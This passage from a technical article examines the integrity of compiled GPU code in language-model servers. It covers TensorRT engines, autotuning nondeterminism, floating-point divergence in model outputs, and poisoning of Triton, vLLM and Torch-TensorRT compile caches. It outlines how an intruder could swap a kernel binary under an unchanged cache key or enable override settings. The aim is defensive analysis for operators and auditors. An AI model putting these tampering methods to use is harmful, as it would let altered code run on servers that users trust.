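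Refitting means copying new weights into an existing engine. PyTorch's *Weight Refit* reports that this takes 80–95% less time than a full rebuild, because the kernel search doesn't have to run again. But during the original build, the builder can't optimize using the values of weights that may change later. NVIDIA's example is GELU, a common activation function. TensorRT normally encodes GELU's coefficients in the kernel and merges the function with the convolution before it. If every coefficient might change, TensorRT can't merge them.

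### A portable engine with unsigned kernels

TensorRT for RTX, NVIDIA's version for PCs and workstations, splits compilation between the developer and the user. NVIDIA's *How TensorRT-RTX Works* describes an ahead-of-time phase that produces a portable engine without needing a GPU. On the user's machine, the runtime loads this engine and compiles the final kernels for that machine's GPU. NVIDIA says the two phases together typically take under 30 seconds.

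The developer can sign the portable engine once for all supported GPUs, though it works only with the TensorRT for RTX version that built it. The final kernels are still generated at run time. TensorRT for RTX compiles some of them during the first inference on a GPU and may compile more during the first inference with a new input shape. NVIDIA also advertises engines that keep producing specialized kernels as the application runs, depending on its workload. A cache can store the compiled kernels for later runs.

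With the product, the publisher doesn't have to build an engine for every GPU, because the last compilation step happens after signing. With standard TensorRT, that step can happen before signing, but only if the publisher has the right GPUs and builds enough engines.

### Loading an engine means running its code

NVIDIA warns that loading an untrusted engine in effect runs untrusted native code on both the host machine and the GPU, and that the format has no sandbox. The runtime turns the file's contents into compiled code, plugin calls and other state inside the server's process, so a malicious engine would probably have the same access as the server to users' requests and anything else in that process. The warning applies to every engine, so an untrusted one isn't safe to load even if `engine_host_code_allowed` is left off.

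NVIDIA requires operators to load only engines they built themselves or received over a trusted, authenticated channel. It also forbids engines from third parties, user uploads, the public internet or any source that the operator doesn't control end to end. Taken literally, that last condition would exclude the prebuilt engines that NIM 1.x downloaded from NVIDIA. Presumably NVIDIA counts its own registry as a trusted channel, and a customer who agrees is trusting NVIDIA to build the engines as well as the images.

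One user's forum post, *Llama-3_3-70b-instruct cannot select tensorrt-llm on L40s*, lists four engine files in such a download, one for each GPU, and a file of checksums. The checksums can reveal a damaged download, but they don't protect against somebody who can replace both the engines and the checksum file, unless that file is signed.

For servers that several customers share, NVIDIA recommends building engines on a trusted host and shipping them over a "signed, integrity-checked transport". In practice, an operator could do it like this:

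1. Set up a build host with the same GPU model, operating system and TensorRT version as the servers, and keep other work off its GPU during the build.
2. Build the engine, hash it and sign the digest.
3. On the server, read the engine into memory, verify the signature and digest of those bytes, and pass the same bytes to TensorRT. If the server checked the file and then opened it again, an intruder could swap it in between.

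The operator has to perform the third step, because TensorRT checks only compatibility when it loads an engine. The procedure requires a trusted build host for each kind of GPU, which is a significant expense for a mixed fleet. It also protects the engine only after the build, so an intruder who controls the build host can send the server a correctly signed malicious engine.

### Matching an engine to audited weights

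Suppose an auditor has tested a model and published the digest of its weight file. An operator can't prove that an engine contains those weights by searching it for the original bytes, because the builder merges and rewrites some of the weights.

NVIDIA gives the example of a convolution followed by batch normalization, which shifts and scales the convolution's output. For one channel, with weight W, bias b, mean μ, standard deviation s, scale γ and shift β, the two steps together compute

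y = γ(Wx + b − μ)/s + β

All of these except the input x are constants, so the builder can replace the two steps with a single one:

y = W′x + b′, where W′ = γW/s and b′ = γ(b − μ)/s + β

If W = 2, b = 1, μ = 3, s = 2, γ = 4 and β = 0.5, then W′ = 4 and b′ = −3.5, and both versions give 16.5 for x = 5. But the engine stores two numbers where the model file had six. Infinitely many sets of six would give the same two, so nobody can recover the audited values from the engine to hash them. With GELU, the coefficients may not be among the stored weights, because they can become constants in the GPU code.

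A verifier who has the audited file could repeat the build and compare digests. The repeat build requires the same GPU model, software and settings. TensorRT must also select the same tactics, which its editable timing cache can force.

In another approach, the build host would hash the weight file, build the engine from exactly those bytes, and sign a statement linking the file's digest to the engine's. SLSA's format can record this, with the engine as the subject and the weight file as a dependency. But SLSA doesn't require the list of dependencies to be complete, so the operator would have to require that it include the weight file. The verifier would also have to trust the host, because the engine's bytes don't prove which weight file it was built from.

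Weight stripping comes closest to keeping the audited file in use. The publisher signs an engine without most of its weights. The server checks the digests of the engine and the original ONNX file, then fills in the missing weights from the ONNX file. Checking the ONNX file matters because NVIDIA's refitting function reports success if it finds all the stripped weights there, and NVIDIA leaves it to the caller to make sure that the model is identical to the one used for the build. The function could therefore report success for an altered file with the right names and shapes.

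Stripping also removes only the weights that the builder doesn't need for optimization. The rest stay in the engine, and the audited digest doesn't cover them. If the server saves the refitted engine to avoid refitting it again, the new file has a digest that nobody has signed. An operator could instead refit from the two signed files at every start, but startup would take longer.

Even then, the digest of the ONNX file covers only the weights, and the code that uses them is in the stripped engine, so a malicious builder could change a kernel while leaving every audited weight intact.

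## Why can the same source produce different kernels on each build?

A verifier who repeats a build on the same GPU model, with the same software and settings, can still get different kernels. The compiler picks some kernels by timing them, and timings vary from run to run. This affects TensorRT by default, and torch.compile and Triton whenever they autotune.

### Autotuning step by step

Written as a program, autotuning is a short loop over a list of configurations:

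```python
def autotune(source, configs, inputs):
    best, best_time = None, float("inf")
    for config in configs:
        kernel = compile(source, config)
        t = average_time(kernel, inputs)   # runs on the actual GPU
        if t < best_time:
            best, best_time = kernel, t
    return best
```

If the compiler is deterministic, every step but one gives the same result each time. The exception is `average_time`, which is a physical measurement.

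A Triton kernel's configuration is a handful of numbers. The tile size is the size of the block of output that one group of threads computes. The number of warps (sets of 32 threads that execute together) determines how many threads share a tile. The number of pipeline stages determines how far ahead of the arithmetic the kernel loads its data. Developers who write a kernel by hand list the configurations to try, along with a key such as the input size, and Triton evaluates the list again whenever the key's value changes. *tritonBLAS* (2025) reports that Triton compiles and times every configuration on the list on the first call for each key.

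Ringlein, Parnell and Stoica (2025) argue in *GPU Performance Portability Needs Autotuning* that JIT compilation and autotuning together let one attention kernel run fast on different platforms without changes to its code.

For the graphs that go through torch.compile, vLLM autotunes only the extra versions that an operator requests for particular batch sizes, because the search can take minutes. vLLM publishes a log of one such search, for the product of an 8 × 2048 matrix and a 2048 × 3072 matrix. Here are six of the ten candidates in it:

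| Candidate | Time (ms) | Tile | Step along the sum | Stages | Warps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| triton_mm_4 | 0.0130 | 16 × 32 | 128 | 5 | 2 |
| triton_mm_8 | 0.0134 | 16 × 64 | 128 | 5 | 4 |
| triton_mm_12 | 0.0148 | 16 × 128 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| mm (cuBLAS) | 0.0160 | | | | |
| triton_mm_3 | 0.0199 | 16 × 32 | 32 | 5 | 2 |
| triton_mm_1 | 0.0203 | 16 × 32 | 128 | 2 | 2 |

Each number in the result is a sum of 2048 products, and with a step of 128 the kernel works through the sum in 16 rounds. The settings matter a lot for speed. `triton_mm_1` differs from the winner only in its number of stages, and it takes 56% longer. The whole search took about ten seconds, most of it spent on compiling.

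### How noise changes the winner

The two fastest candidates are only 0.0004 ms apart. As an illustration, suppose that each timing has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2%. The difference between the two timings then has a standard deviation of

√((0.02 × 0.0130)² + (0.02 × 0.0134)²) ≈ 0.00037 ms

The true gap is 1.07 times that, so the slower candidate wins about 14% of the time. If the error is 0.5%, the gap is 4.3 standard deviations and the slower candidate wins roughly once in 100,000 builds. (The log also gives the runner-up 97.4% of the winner's speed, a slightly smaller gap than the rounded times imply. That would raise the 14% to about 18%.)

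A model has many operations, and two builds differ if the choice for even one operation changes. With a 14% chance of an upset, two builds agree on one operation with probability 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. If ten operations each have that chance of an upset, the builds agree on all ten with probability 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%. For twenty operations, the probability is 0.4%. With an error of 0.5%, the builds would almost always match.

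The realistic measurement error depends on the kernel. *From Roofline to Ruggedness* (2026) reports that the speed of five matrix products varied by only 0.04–0.10% over 50 separate runs each, which is too little to reverse a 3% gap between candidates. But at the reported speeds, those products took 0.3 to 1.4 ms, at least twenty times as long as the one in vLLM's log. The relative variation can be much larger for short kernels because the fixed overhead of launching and timing them makes up more of the measurement, as *Autotuning GPU Thread Block Sizes for Large-Scale Stencil Applications* (2026) explains. In *KernelBrain* (2026), the 90th percentile of a kernel's running time was 0.2% to 7.7% above its median, and the variation was large enough to reorder close candidates.

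Those percentiles describe single runs, and an autotuner can average many runs. Averaging removes independent errors but not a disturbance that lasts throughout one candidate's test, such as another job starting on the same GPU. So 14% is probably too high for a quiet machine and may be about right for a busy one.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched 72 candidate kernels for each of nine matrix shapes. They ran the same search three times on one A100, and the winner changed for one of the nine shapes. If that rate is typical, rebuilding a model with dozens of tuned shapes will probably change at least one kernel.

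### What else affects the choice

NVIDIA lists other work on the GPU and fluctuations in clock speed as reasons why successive TensorRT builds can select different implementations. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, separate builds typically do not produce engines that return bit-identical results. OpenXLA, the project behind the machine-learning compiler XLA, also cites overheating and the host's scheduling of other programs as causes.

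The choice of kernels also depends on input size. A tile that suits 8 tokens may be slow for 2,048, so tuning for a different batch size can produce different kernels from the same source. In TensorRT, the kernels can also change if an operator declares the same range of sizes but asks the builder to optimize for a different size within it.

The GPU model affects the choice of configuration more than noise does. When Cooper and colleagues ran their search on an A100, an L40S and an H100, the same configuration won on all three GPUs for only three of the nine shapes.

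Somebody who can run jobs on the GPU during tuning can therefore influence which kernel the server uses. This attack is weak because it can push the autotuner towards a slower or less accurate candidate, but not towards code that the compiler didn't generate.

### Why a different kernel can give a different answer

If every candidate returned the same numbers, the choice would affect only speed. But computers round after each floating-point addition, so the result of a sum depends on the order of its terms. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2. In float32, the standard 32-bit format, the two orders give:

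(0.1 + (−0.1)) + 0.2 ≈ 0.200000003

(0.1 + 0.2) + (−0.1) ≈ 0.200000018

Binary fractions can't represent 0.1 or 0.2 exactly, so neither result is exactly 0.2. In the second line, 0.1 + 0.2 has to be rounded to one of the numbers available near 0.3, which are twice as far apart as those near 0.2. The subtraction doesn't undo the rounding error. In BF16, a 16-bit format that language models commonly use, the same two sums come to about 0.2002 and 0.2012, a difference of half a percent.

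A matrix multiplication kernel adds up thousands of terms, and its configuration can change their order. One important setting is the split factor. With a factor of 1, one group of threads adds all the products for an output. With a factor of 4, four groups each add a quarter of the products, and the kernel then combines the four subtotals. Cooper and colleagues tried five split factors on six matrix shapes, and for every shape, each factor gave a different output.

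The 72 candidates in Cooper and colleagues' search produced only four distinct outputs, because tile height and width, warps and stages changed how the GPU scheduled the work but not the order of addition. The two fastest candidates in vLLM's log have the same step along the sum, so exchanging them might change the binary without changing any result. That isn't guaranteed, because Cooper and colleagues tested one version of Triton, with tensor cores (the GPU's specialized matrix units) turned off.

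An autotuner can also sacrifice accuracy for speed. When Cooper and colleagues let their autotuner choose the number format as well, it picked TF32, a faster format that keeps fewer digits, in 26 of 27 cases. The largest error with TF32 was about 160 times the largest error with full float32.

SemanticDiff's *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script*, a copy of a PyTorch commit, describes a test that isolates the autotuner's effect on a model's results. The developer ran each model twice, the second time with deliberately distorted timing results so that the compiler would choose differently. The results changed for BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet, but the developer couldn't reproduce a change for DistillGPT2.

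### From rounding errors to different text

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. Under greedy decoding, the server always picks the most probable token, so a rounding error changes the output only if the top two are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show two runs on the same question. In one, the model gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The answers diverge at that word, and each later token depends on the text before it.

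Near-ties are common enough to matter in long answers. Cooper and colleagues define the margin as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the top two probabilities. In their data, about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1, and within this range the share of positions below a margin x is roughly 0.1x. Switching between GPU models in BF16 shifted the margin by a median of 0.063. About half of such shifts are toward the runner-up, so roughly 0.3% of tokens would flip (0.1 × 0.063 ÷ 2). Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of at least one flip would then be about 95% (1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰).

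In measurements, between 31% and 100% of problems got different answer text on at least one pair of GPU models, depending on the model and the benchmark. Doing the arithmetic in float32 cut this to at most about 0.5%. Extra precision makes flips rarer but doesn't eliminate them, because they fall only in proportion to the noise.

When a model's output text changes, its test score can change too. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek in 12 set-ups, which combined two GPU models, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. The contest has only 30 problems, so this is a difference of less than three problems.

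These language-model experiments changed the GPU or the batch, which affects many kernels at once, so none of them isolates autotuning noise. A rebuild on the same machine would change fewer kernels and should alter fewer answers, but the mechanism is the same.

### Four kinds of sameness

People who call a build "reproducible" can mean any of four things:

| Property | Two builds have it if | How it can fail |
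|---|---|---|
| Same choice | The autotuner picks the same configuration for every operation | Timing noise, another GPU model, other input shapes |
| Same binary | The kernels have the same digests | A different choice, compiler version or target GPU |
| Same output | The servers return identical bits for identical requests | A different order of addition, even with the same binaries |
| Same meaning | Each kernel computes what its source specifies, within an accepted rounding error | A compiler bug or tampering |

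A digest comparison only checks whether two binaries are identical. When autotuning is on, a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering, because a legitimate rebuild can also cause one. An auditor may therefore at first attribute an intruder's altered kernel to timing variation during autotuning. To address this, the auditor could compile every candidate and accept any of the resulting digests.

Servers with the same binaries can return different outputs. One cause is atomic addition, in which groups of threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In each of 18 cases, Cooper and colleagues ran a kernel of this kind 50 times on the same input, and in 15 of them all 50 results were different. This is rarely the problem in a model server, because answering a request typically involves no atomic additions, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

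The usual cause is batching. A server processes several users' requests together, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that GPU kernels divide up a sum differently depending on the size of their input, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) adds that a change in the batch can also change the kernel variant or tile size. Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

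Different binaries can also produce the same output. In the three-GPU comparison by Cooper and colleagues, the winning configurations differed for six shapes, but the outputs were still identical for four of them.

Users mostly care about kernels having the same meaning, which the other three properties don't establish. A compiler with a bug can make the same choice and write the same binary on every build, and that binary can return the same wrong output each time. Matching outputs on test requests don't prove that the meaning is the same either, since a kernel might return wrong outputs only on inputs the tests don't include.

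### Pinning the choice

The most direct remedy is to record the autotuner's choices and reuse them. TensorRT has an editable timing cache for this. On the first build, the operator enables it with a builder flag and saves the cache file and the log, which lists the available tactics and the selected one for each layer. Before the next build, the operator assigns the builder a tactic for each layer that should stay fixed. According to NVIDIA's *Optimizing Builder Performance*, a timing cache is specific to the GPU, the CUDA and TensorRT versions and some builder settings, so the operator must repeat this for every upgrade and every kind of GPU. The cache fixes the choice of tactics but does not guarantee that two engine files will be identical byte for byte.

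XLA can also save its tuning results and load them in later builds. By default, the compiler times any operation that has no saved result, but with `--xla_fail_on_autotune_cache_miss` it stops with an error instead. FlashInfer has a mode that never times anything and uses a default if it finds no saved result. XLA users have to track compiler versions themselves, according to OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)*, and saved results work well only on the type of GPU that produced them.

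Other systems share tuning results mainly to save time. PyTorch can keep them in a database for a whole cluster, as Ulgen and Larsen describe in *Compile Time Caching Configuration*. SGLang uses an autotuning mode of torch.compile, and SGLang's *Enabling cache for torch.compile* recommends copying one filled cache to every machine. Govedič and colleagues recommend the same for vLLM. All the machines then use the same tuning choices.

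For attestation, it is better to fix the kernel settings in the source code. In a guide to PyTorch's FlexAttention, drisspg (2025) recommends autotuning during development and then writing the winning settings into the production code. If the signed image includes that code, the attestation covers the settings. The server still generates the binary at run time, but an auditor needs only one expected digest for each combination of kernel, GPU architecture and compiler version, instead of one for every candidate configuration.

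Pinning a configuration adds little run time if it suits the work. Cooper and colleagues chose two configurations in advance, one for small batches and one for large, and used them on all three GPUs. On the eight shapes that real models use, the pinned configurations took a median of 1.4% longer than the best configuration, and at most 21.9% longer. On an awkward test shape that none of the models uses, they took 29 to 70 times as long.

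### Compiling without timing

A compiler can also choose kernels by a fixed rule. PyTorch's *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* describes a setting that also puts Inductor in a deterministic mode, where it avoids on-device timing that affects numerical results. For matrix multiplication and attention, Inductor then uses the kernel that PyTorch would run without compilation. For sums and similar operations, it picks a Triton configuration by rule of thumb. In the distorted-timing test, this mode removed the differences. In vLLM's log, the uncompiled choice is cuBLAS, which took 0.0160 ms, 23% longer than the fastest kernel.

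XLA can turn autotuning off and take the first valid configuration. A stricter XLA option also excludes operations whose results vary from run to run, and compilation fails if the model needs one that has no deterministic version. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.ops.determinism* documents a rule for some Triton kernels when the installed Triton can't save tuning results. The rule is to take the configuration with the lowest estimated cost and break ties by the number of warps. *tritonBLAS* uses an analytical model to predict how fast each configuration should be instead of timing it.

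AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* includes a more drastic setting that disables torch.compile altogether, as `-cc.mode=0` does in vLLM.

### Keeping the output fixed

A user's answer can still depend on other people's requests even with pinning and fixed rules. To prevent this, the server needs batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, generating 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. The matrix multiplication kernels alone were about 20% slower than cuBLAS.

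Both major open-source servers, SGLang and vLLM, have since adopted the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on vLLM's version, which is still in beta. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, this mode runs without torch.compile on recent NVIDIA GPUs if vLLM has a table of tuned matrix settings for the model. An operator who turns it on for reproducible answers may therefore also have less generated code to account for.

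*LLM-42* keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server generates tokens as usual, periodically replays them in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. It does this extra computation only for requests that need determinism.

These methods give repeatable answers on one kind of GPU. To get the same bits on different kinds, Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that fix the order of addition and avoid tensor cores, whose internal rounding varies between GPU generations. The outputs of the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, were then identical on the A100, L40S and H100. Without tensor cores, the median matrix product took 2.4 times as long as with TF32 when generating tokens and 5.6 times as long when processing prompts. Attention still used ordinary kernels, and a rounding difference in them on the H100 caused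 one problem across all the benchmarks to diverge.

With outputs this stable, an auditor could replay a logged request on another kind of GPU and treat a mismatch as a reason to investigate, whereas on an ordinary server the auditor should expect a mismatch.

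## What does a server check before it runs a kernel from a cache?

Before a server runs a cached kernel, it checks that the entry matches the source, compiler version, settings and GPU, but not that the stored bytes are the ones the compiler wrote. Sharing a filled compile cache gives every machine the same tuning choices, but also the same binaries, including any that somebody has altered.

### How compiled code outlives the server

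Operators keep compiled code because recompiling it is slow. Fan (2025), in *Keep Warm with Portable torch.compile Caches*, timed the first run of ResNet-152, an image classifier, at 21.1 seconds with an empty cache and 8.9 seconds with a filled one. According to AWS Neuron's *Compilation Cache*, compiling a large graph for Amazon's AI chips can take several minutes or more. Building a large model's TensorRT engine can take minutes to hours, according to PyTorch's *Engine Caching*.

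torch.compile keeps several caches on disk by default, as Ulgen explains:

| Cache | Contents |
|---|---|
| AOTAutogradCache | Graphs from the AOTAutograd stage |
| FXGraphCache | Graphs from the Inductor stage |
| TritonCache | Cubins and Triton's other output files |
| InductorCache | A bundle of the FXGraphCache and the TritonCache |
| AutotuningCache | Results of the timing tests |
| PGO-cache | Decisions about which input sizes to treat as variable |

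A false entry does more damage in some of these caches than in others. An altered cubin can compute anything, while a false tuning result should only select a slower or less accurate kernel, as long as the file itself is safe to load.

The simplest way to move a cache is to copy its directory. Fan has done this with PyTorch's caches, and vLLM suggests it for deployments. PyTorch also offers a portable bundle, called Mega-Cache, which packs the caches into one string of bytes:

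```python
# On the first machine, after compiling and running the model
artifact_bytes, cache_info = torch.compiler.save_cache_artifacts()

# On another machine, before the first call
torch.compiler.load_cache_artifacts(artifact_bytes)
```

The second call fills the new machine's caches from the bundle. According to Ulgen, PyTorch checks that the PyTorch version, the Triton version and the GPU match, which prevents crashes but not tampering. The bundle is the only argument listed for PyTorch's *torch.compiler.load_cache_artifacts*, so a caller can't also pass an expected digest. In Debian's copy of PyTorch's *triton_bundler.py*, the record for each bundled kernel has a kernel hash, a device number and a list of files with their names and contents, but no field for a signature. An operator can still hash the whole bundle before loading it and compare the result with a digest from a safer source.

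A cluster can also share compiled code through a remote store, such as a Redis database. Ulgen and Larsen note that when Inductor finds an entry there, it saves a copy on the local disk and uses that copy in later runs. Triton can also use Redis. Its code connects to a host and port without a password, asks for files by cache key and file name, and returns whatever the database holds. If the network doesn't restrict access to the database, anyone who can reach it can supply kernels to every machine that uses it.

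AWS Neuron's version uses a shared network folder. A machine that lacks an entry checks the folder before compiling. If the folder already has an entry for a given key, saving another one under that key does nothing. This is a sensible way to handle two machines finishing the same job at once, but if a malicious entry is saved first, other machines can't replace it by saving their own results.

### What Triton's key covers

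A cache key is a hash of the compilation's inputs. Red Hat gives the formula for Triton's, which joins five parts into one string and takes the SHA-256 hash:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Compiler | Triton's version and the contents of its core files |
| Source | The kernel's code, name, argument types, constants and attributes |
| Backend | The GPU platform and architecture |
| Options | Compilation options, such as the number of warps |
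| Environment | The environment variables that Triton's developers have marked as relevant |

Triton encodes the hash as text and uses it to name the directory that holds the compiled kernel. If a developer rewrites a kernel but keeps its name, Triton computes a new hash and compiles the new version. The old entry stays on disk, but Triton doesn't use it for the new source.

None of the five parts depends on the compiled binary. Take the kernel from the earlier example, which adds 1 to every element of a tensor. An intruder changes the 1 to a 2 in a copy of the source and compiles it on another machine with the same kind of GPU. Triton files the result under a different key, because the source is different. The intruder then copies the new cubin into the original kernel's directory on the server, over the old one. With invented hashes, the two entries compare like this:

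| | Original entry | Altered entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source on the server | `v + 1` | `v + 1` |
| Cache key | `K7QM...` | `K7QM...` |
| Digest of the cubin | `3fa1...` | `b92e...` |
| Result for x = 5 | 6 | 7 |

When the server next starts, it hashes the same inputs, gets `K7QM...`, finds a directory with that name and loads the cubin. The lookup doesn't use the cubin's digest. The intruder can also leave the readable PTX file beside the cubin unchanged, so an auditor who opens it will see correct code.

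The key also does not protect the entry, because it is not secret. Anyone who can list the cache directory can read the key, and anyone with the same image, settings and GPU can compute it.

If the hash were of the stored bytes, the server could check an entry by hashing what it had loaded and comparing the two. Some build systems use hashes of both stored bytes and inputs. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations*, part of a handbook on the build tool Bazel, distinguishes a store that finds files by their own digests from an action cache, which maps a build step's inputs to its result. A client can verify the bytes from the store, but the mapping doesn't prove that a trusted party produced the result. Adding a digest to each of Triton's entries would catch disk errors, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who can replace both the entry and its digest. The checksum file in NIM's engine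 downloads has the same limitation.

An altered cache can also make an intrusion outlast a restart. Suppose an intruder breaks into a container and alters a kernel on a mounted cache volume. The operator notices something odd and restarts the container from the signed image. The admission controller verifies the image, which is intact, but the server then loads the altered kernel from the volume.

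### Settings that bypass the key

Triton has a setting for developers that replaces a kernel's code without touching the cache. Red Hat explains that with `TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE=1`, Triton first looks for a hand-supplied version of the kernel in an override directory, by default `~/.triton/override/`. The supplied version can be one of the intermediate forms, PTX, or the AMD equivalent. If Triton finds a match, it uses that version and skips the cache lookup. Developers use this to optimize generated code by hand, try out alternatives and debug one stage of compilation at a time.

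The setting is off by default, and writing to the override directory has no effect unless it is on. But the setting is an environment variable, which under Kubernetes an operator can set in the deployment's configuration, outside the image. A policy that verifies only the image's digest would accept a container with the override switched on. An operator who relies on admission control should also reject production containers that set this variable.

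Another variable, `TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER`, can replace the cache code with a Python class that the operator names. NVIDIA's *core.ssm.triton_cache_manager* documents one such class, which prevents errors when several processes build a Triton cache on a shared file system such as Lustre. An operator could also install a class that verifies each file, but an intruder who controls the setting could install one that returns other files.

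### An engine cache that ignores the weights

Torch-TensorRT is a compiler that lets PyTorch run parts of a model with TensorRT, and it can cache the engines it builds. For each of those parts, it sets all the named parameters to zero and hashes the resulting structure. If the cache has an engine under that hash, Torch-TensorRT loads it and copies in the current weights by refitting. Otherwise, it builds an engine and saves it as `engine.bin`.

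PyTorch's developers deliberately left the weights out of the cache key. A company that fine-tunes the same model every week can build the engine once and refit it 51 times over the rest of the year, and all 52 versions will have the same key.

An auditor therefore can't determine from the key which weights an engine contained when it entered the cache. Refitting should correct the weights, but it doesn't change the engine's code. An attacker also doesn't need the company's private weights to prepare a malicious engine under the right key. Knowing the architecture and the compiler's settings would probably be enough, and many companies start from openly published models. NVIDIA's rule against loading engines from untrusted sources should apply to a cache as much as to a download.

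By default, the cache is a folder in `/tmp` with the same name on every machine. On a typical Linux system, any user can create files in `/tmp`, so on a shared machine another user might create the folder first and keep control of it. PyTorch also lets developers write their own storage backend, such as one that uses Amazon's S3 storage service. The backend returns an engine for a given hash, so anyone with permission to write to that storage can choose the code that the servers load.

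### vLLM's warning to operators

vLLM's *Security* is direct about the risk. vLLM assumes that its cache directories are private and trusted, and it loads their contents without any cryptographic check. Some of the file formats support arbitrary code execution. (Python's pickle is a well-known format of this kind.) An intruder who can write to the cache may therefore not have to produce any GPU code, because a malicious file could run on the CPU with the server's own privileges.

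vLLM tells operators to treat the cache directory "with the same care as the vLLM installation itself". Only the account that runs vLLM should be able to read or write it. Operators should copy cache files between environments only if the files come from a trusted build pipeline, and should mount cache volumes only from trusted storage.

By default, vLLM keeps most of the files that need protecting under `~/.cache/vllm`, including its compiled graphs, Triton's kernels, FlashInfer's tuning results and downloaded files such as tokenizers. If an operator turns off vLLM's compile cache, Triton goes back to caching its kernels in `~/.triton/cache`, which needs its own permissions.

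The advice is sound and compatible with vLLM's suggestion to copy the cache to new machines. But the operator could verify the installation's signature, while only file permissions and the operator's records show where the cache came from. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) proposes signature checks in Triton's kernel loader to address this.

AWS Neuron describes a workflow close to a trusted build pipeline. A build team compiles the model, tests the result, and saves it to the shared folder only if the tests pass. On the servers, `VLLM_NEURON_DISABLE_WARMUP_COMPILE=1` turns a missing local entry into a fatal error, so a server can't compile a graph that the build team never tested. This makes the set of compiled graphs predictable, but the servers still depend on nobody having changed the folder since the tests. AWS Neuron's key is an MD5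 hash, and attackers can construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. That weakness hardly matters here, because an attacker who can write to the folder can save altered files under the correct key.

### When the key leaves something out

A cache can also return the wrong code without an intruder. If a setting affects the compiled code but isn't part of the cache key, two servers that differ only in that setting will share an entry, and the second will run code compiled for the first.

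This has happened in vLLM. Its debugging guide describes PyTorch's own compile cache as "rock-stable" but says vLLM's is "unfortunately not always correct". According to the guide, the usual cause is a factor missing from the cache key. An operator who suspects this can set `VLLM_DISABLE_COMPILE_CACHE=1` to see whether the problem goes away, though warm starts will then be much slower.

vLLM's key has to cover the configuration, PyTorch's settings and the code of the model, and all of these change from release to release. vLLM's *[torch.compile] config hashing refactor follow-ups* (2026) describes a change intended to make omissions less likely. vLLM moved towards an opt-out model, in which every configuration field goes into the key unless a developer excludes it. In the source code for vLLM's attention settings, vLLM now starts from a list of ignored factors, and the list is empty. A developer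 who forgets about a new field under this rule causes some unnecessary compilation, whereas forgetting to include one could cause wrong results.

Triton's developers have also had to extend what their cache checks. In Triton 3.5.0, they reworked `constexpr_function`, which marks functions that Triton evaluates during compilation, "to support cache invalidation", according to the release notes. This suggests that earlier versions could miss a change in such a function and reuse an old kernel.

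An attacker can exploit an incomplete cache key without write access to any files. In an example from SLSA, a build cache identifies a compiled file only by the digest of its source, `auth.cc`. The attacker builds the unmodified source with a compiler flag that replaces the call `CheckAuth(ctx)` with `true`. The cache stores the result under the usual key, so later builds of `auth.cc` get a version that doesn't check authorization.

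For a model server, the equivalent would be a shared cache whose key omits, for example, the compiler passes users can supply through vLLM's configuration. One user's pass could then change another user's kernels.

### What SLSA requires of a build cache

SLSA's Build Level 3 requires the platform to make it impossible for a build to "inject false entries into a build cache used by another build", an attack known as cache poisoning. SLSA restates this requirement in terms of the build's output, which "MUST be identical whether or not the cache is used".

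SLSA recommends that the key cover every input to the cached file, including indirect ones such as the compiler. In addition, the cache must be writable only by the trusted control plane, or each entry must have its own Level 3 provenance. One of these protections is necessary because an attacker can note the key of a legitimate build, compile a malicious version and write it to the cache under that key, as the intruder did with the kernel that adds 1.

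These rules don't bind model servers, but they are a useful standard for comparison. Triton's key comes reasonably close to covering every input. The server caches don't meet the restriction on writing, because the process that runs the model also writes the cache, and the entries have no provenance.

Autotuned kernels can fail the identity test even if nobody tampers with them, so an operator needs to pin the tuning choices before testing a cache by recompiling without it.

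A recent attack shows why SLSA has a rule for caches. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how attackers released 84 malicious package files through the TanStack project's account on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, on May 11, 2026. The attack had these steps:

1. The attacker proposed a code change from a copy of the repository. A misconfigured workflow on GitHub ran the proposed code with the trusted repository's permissions.
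2. That code put malicious files into a package cache, under the key that the project's release workflow would look up later.
3. The release workflow restored the cache and ran the malicious code, which took a credential from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

The packages had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and release workflow, so checking the signature and the expected builder would not have exposed the attack. According to SLSA, the packages' build platform didn't isolate its builds as Level 3 requires, although some reports called the attestations Level 3. A platform with that isolation would have stopped the attack at the second step.

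TanStack's cache and a model server's cache can fail in the same way, because the software accepts an entry if its key matches. At TanStack the damage happened before signing and left a misleading attestation to examine, but on a model server it can happen after signing and leave none.

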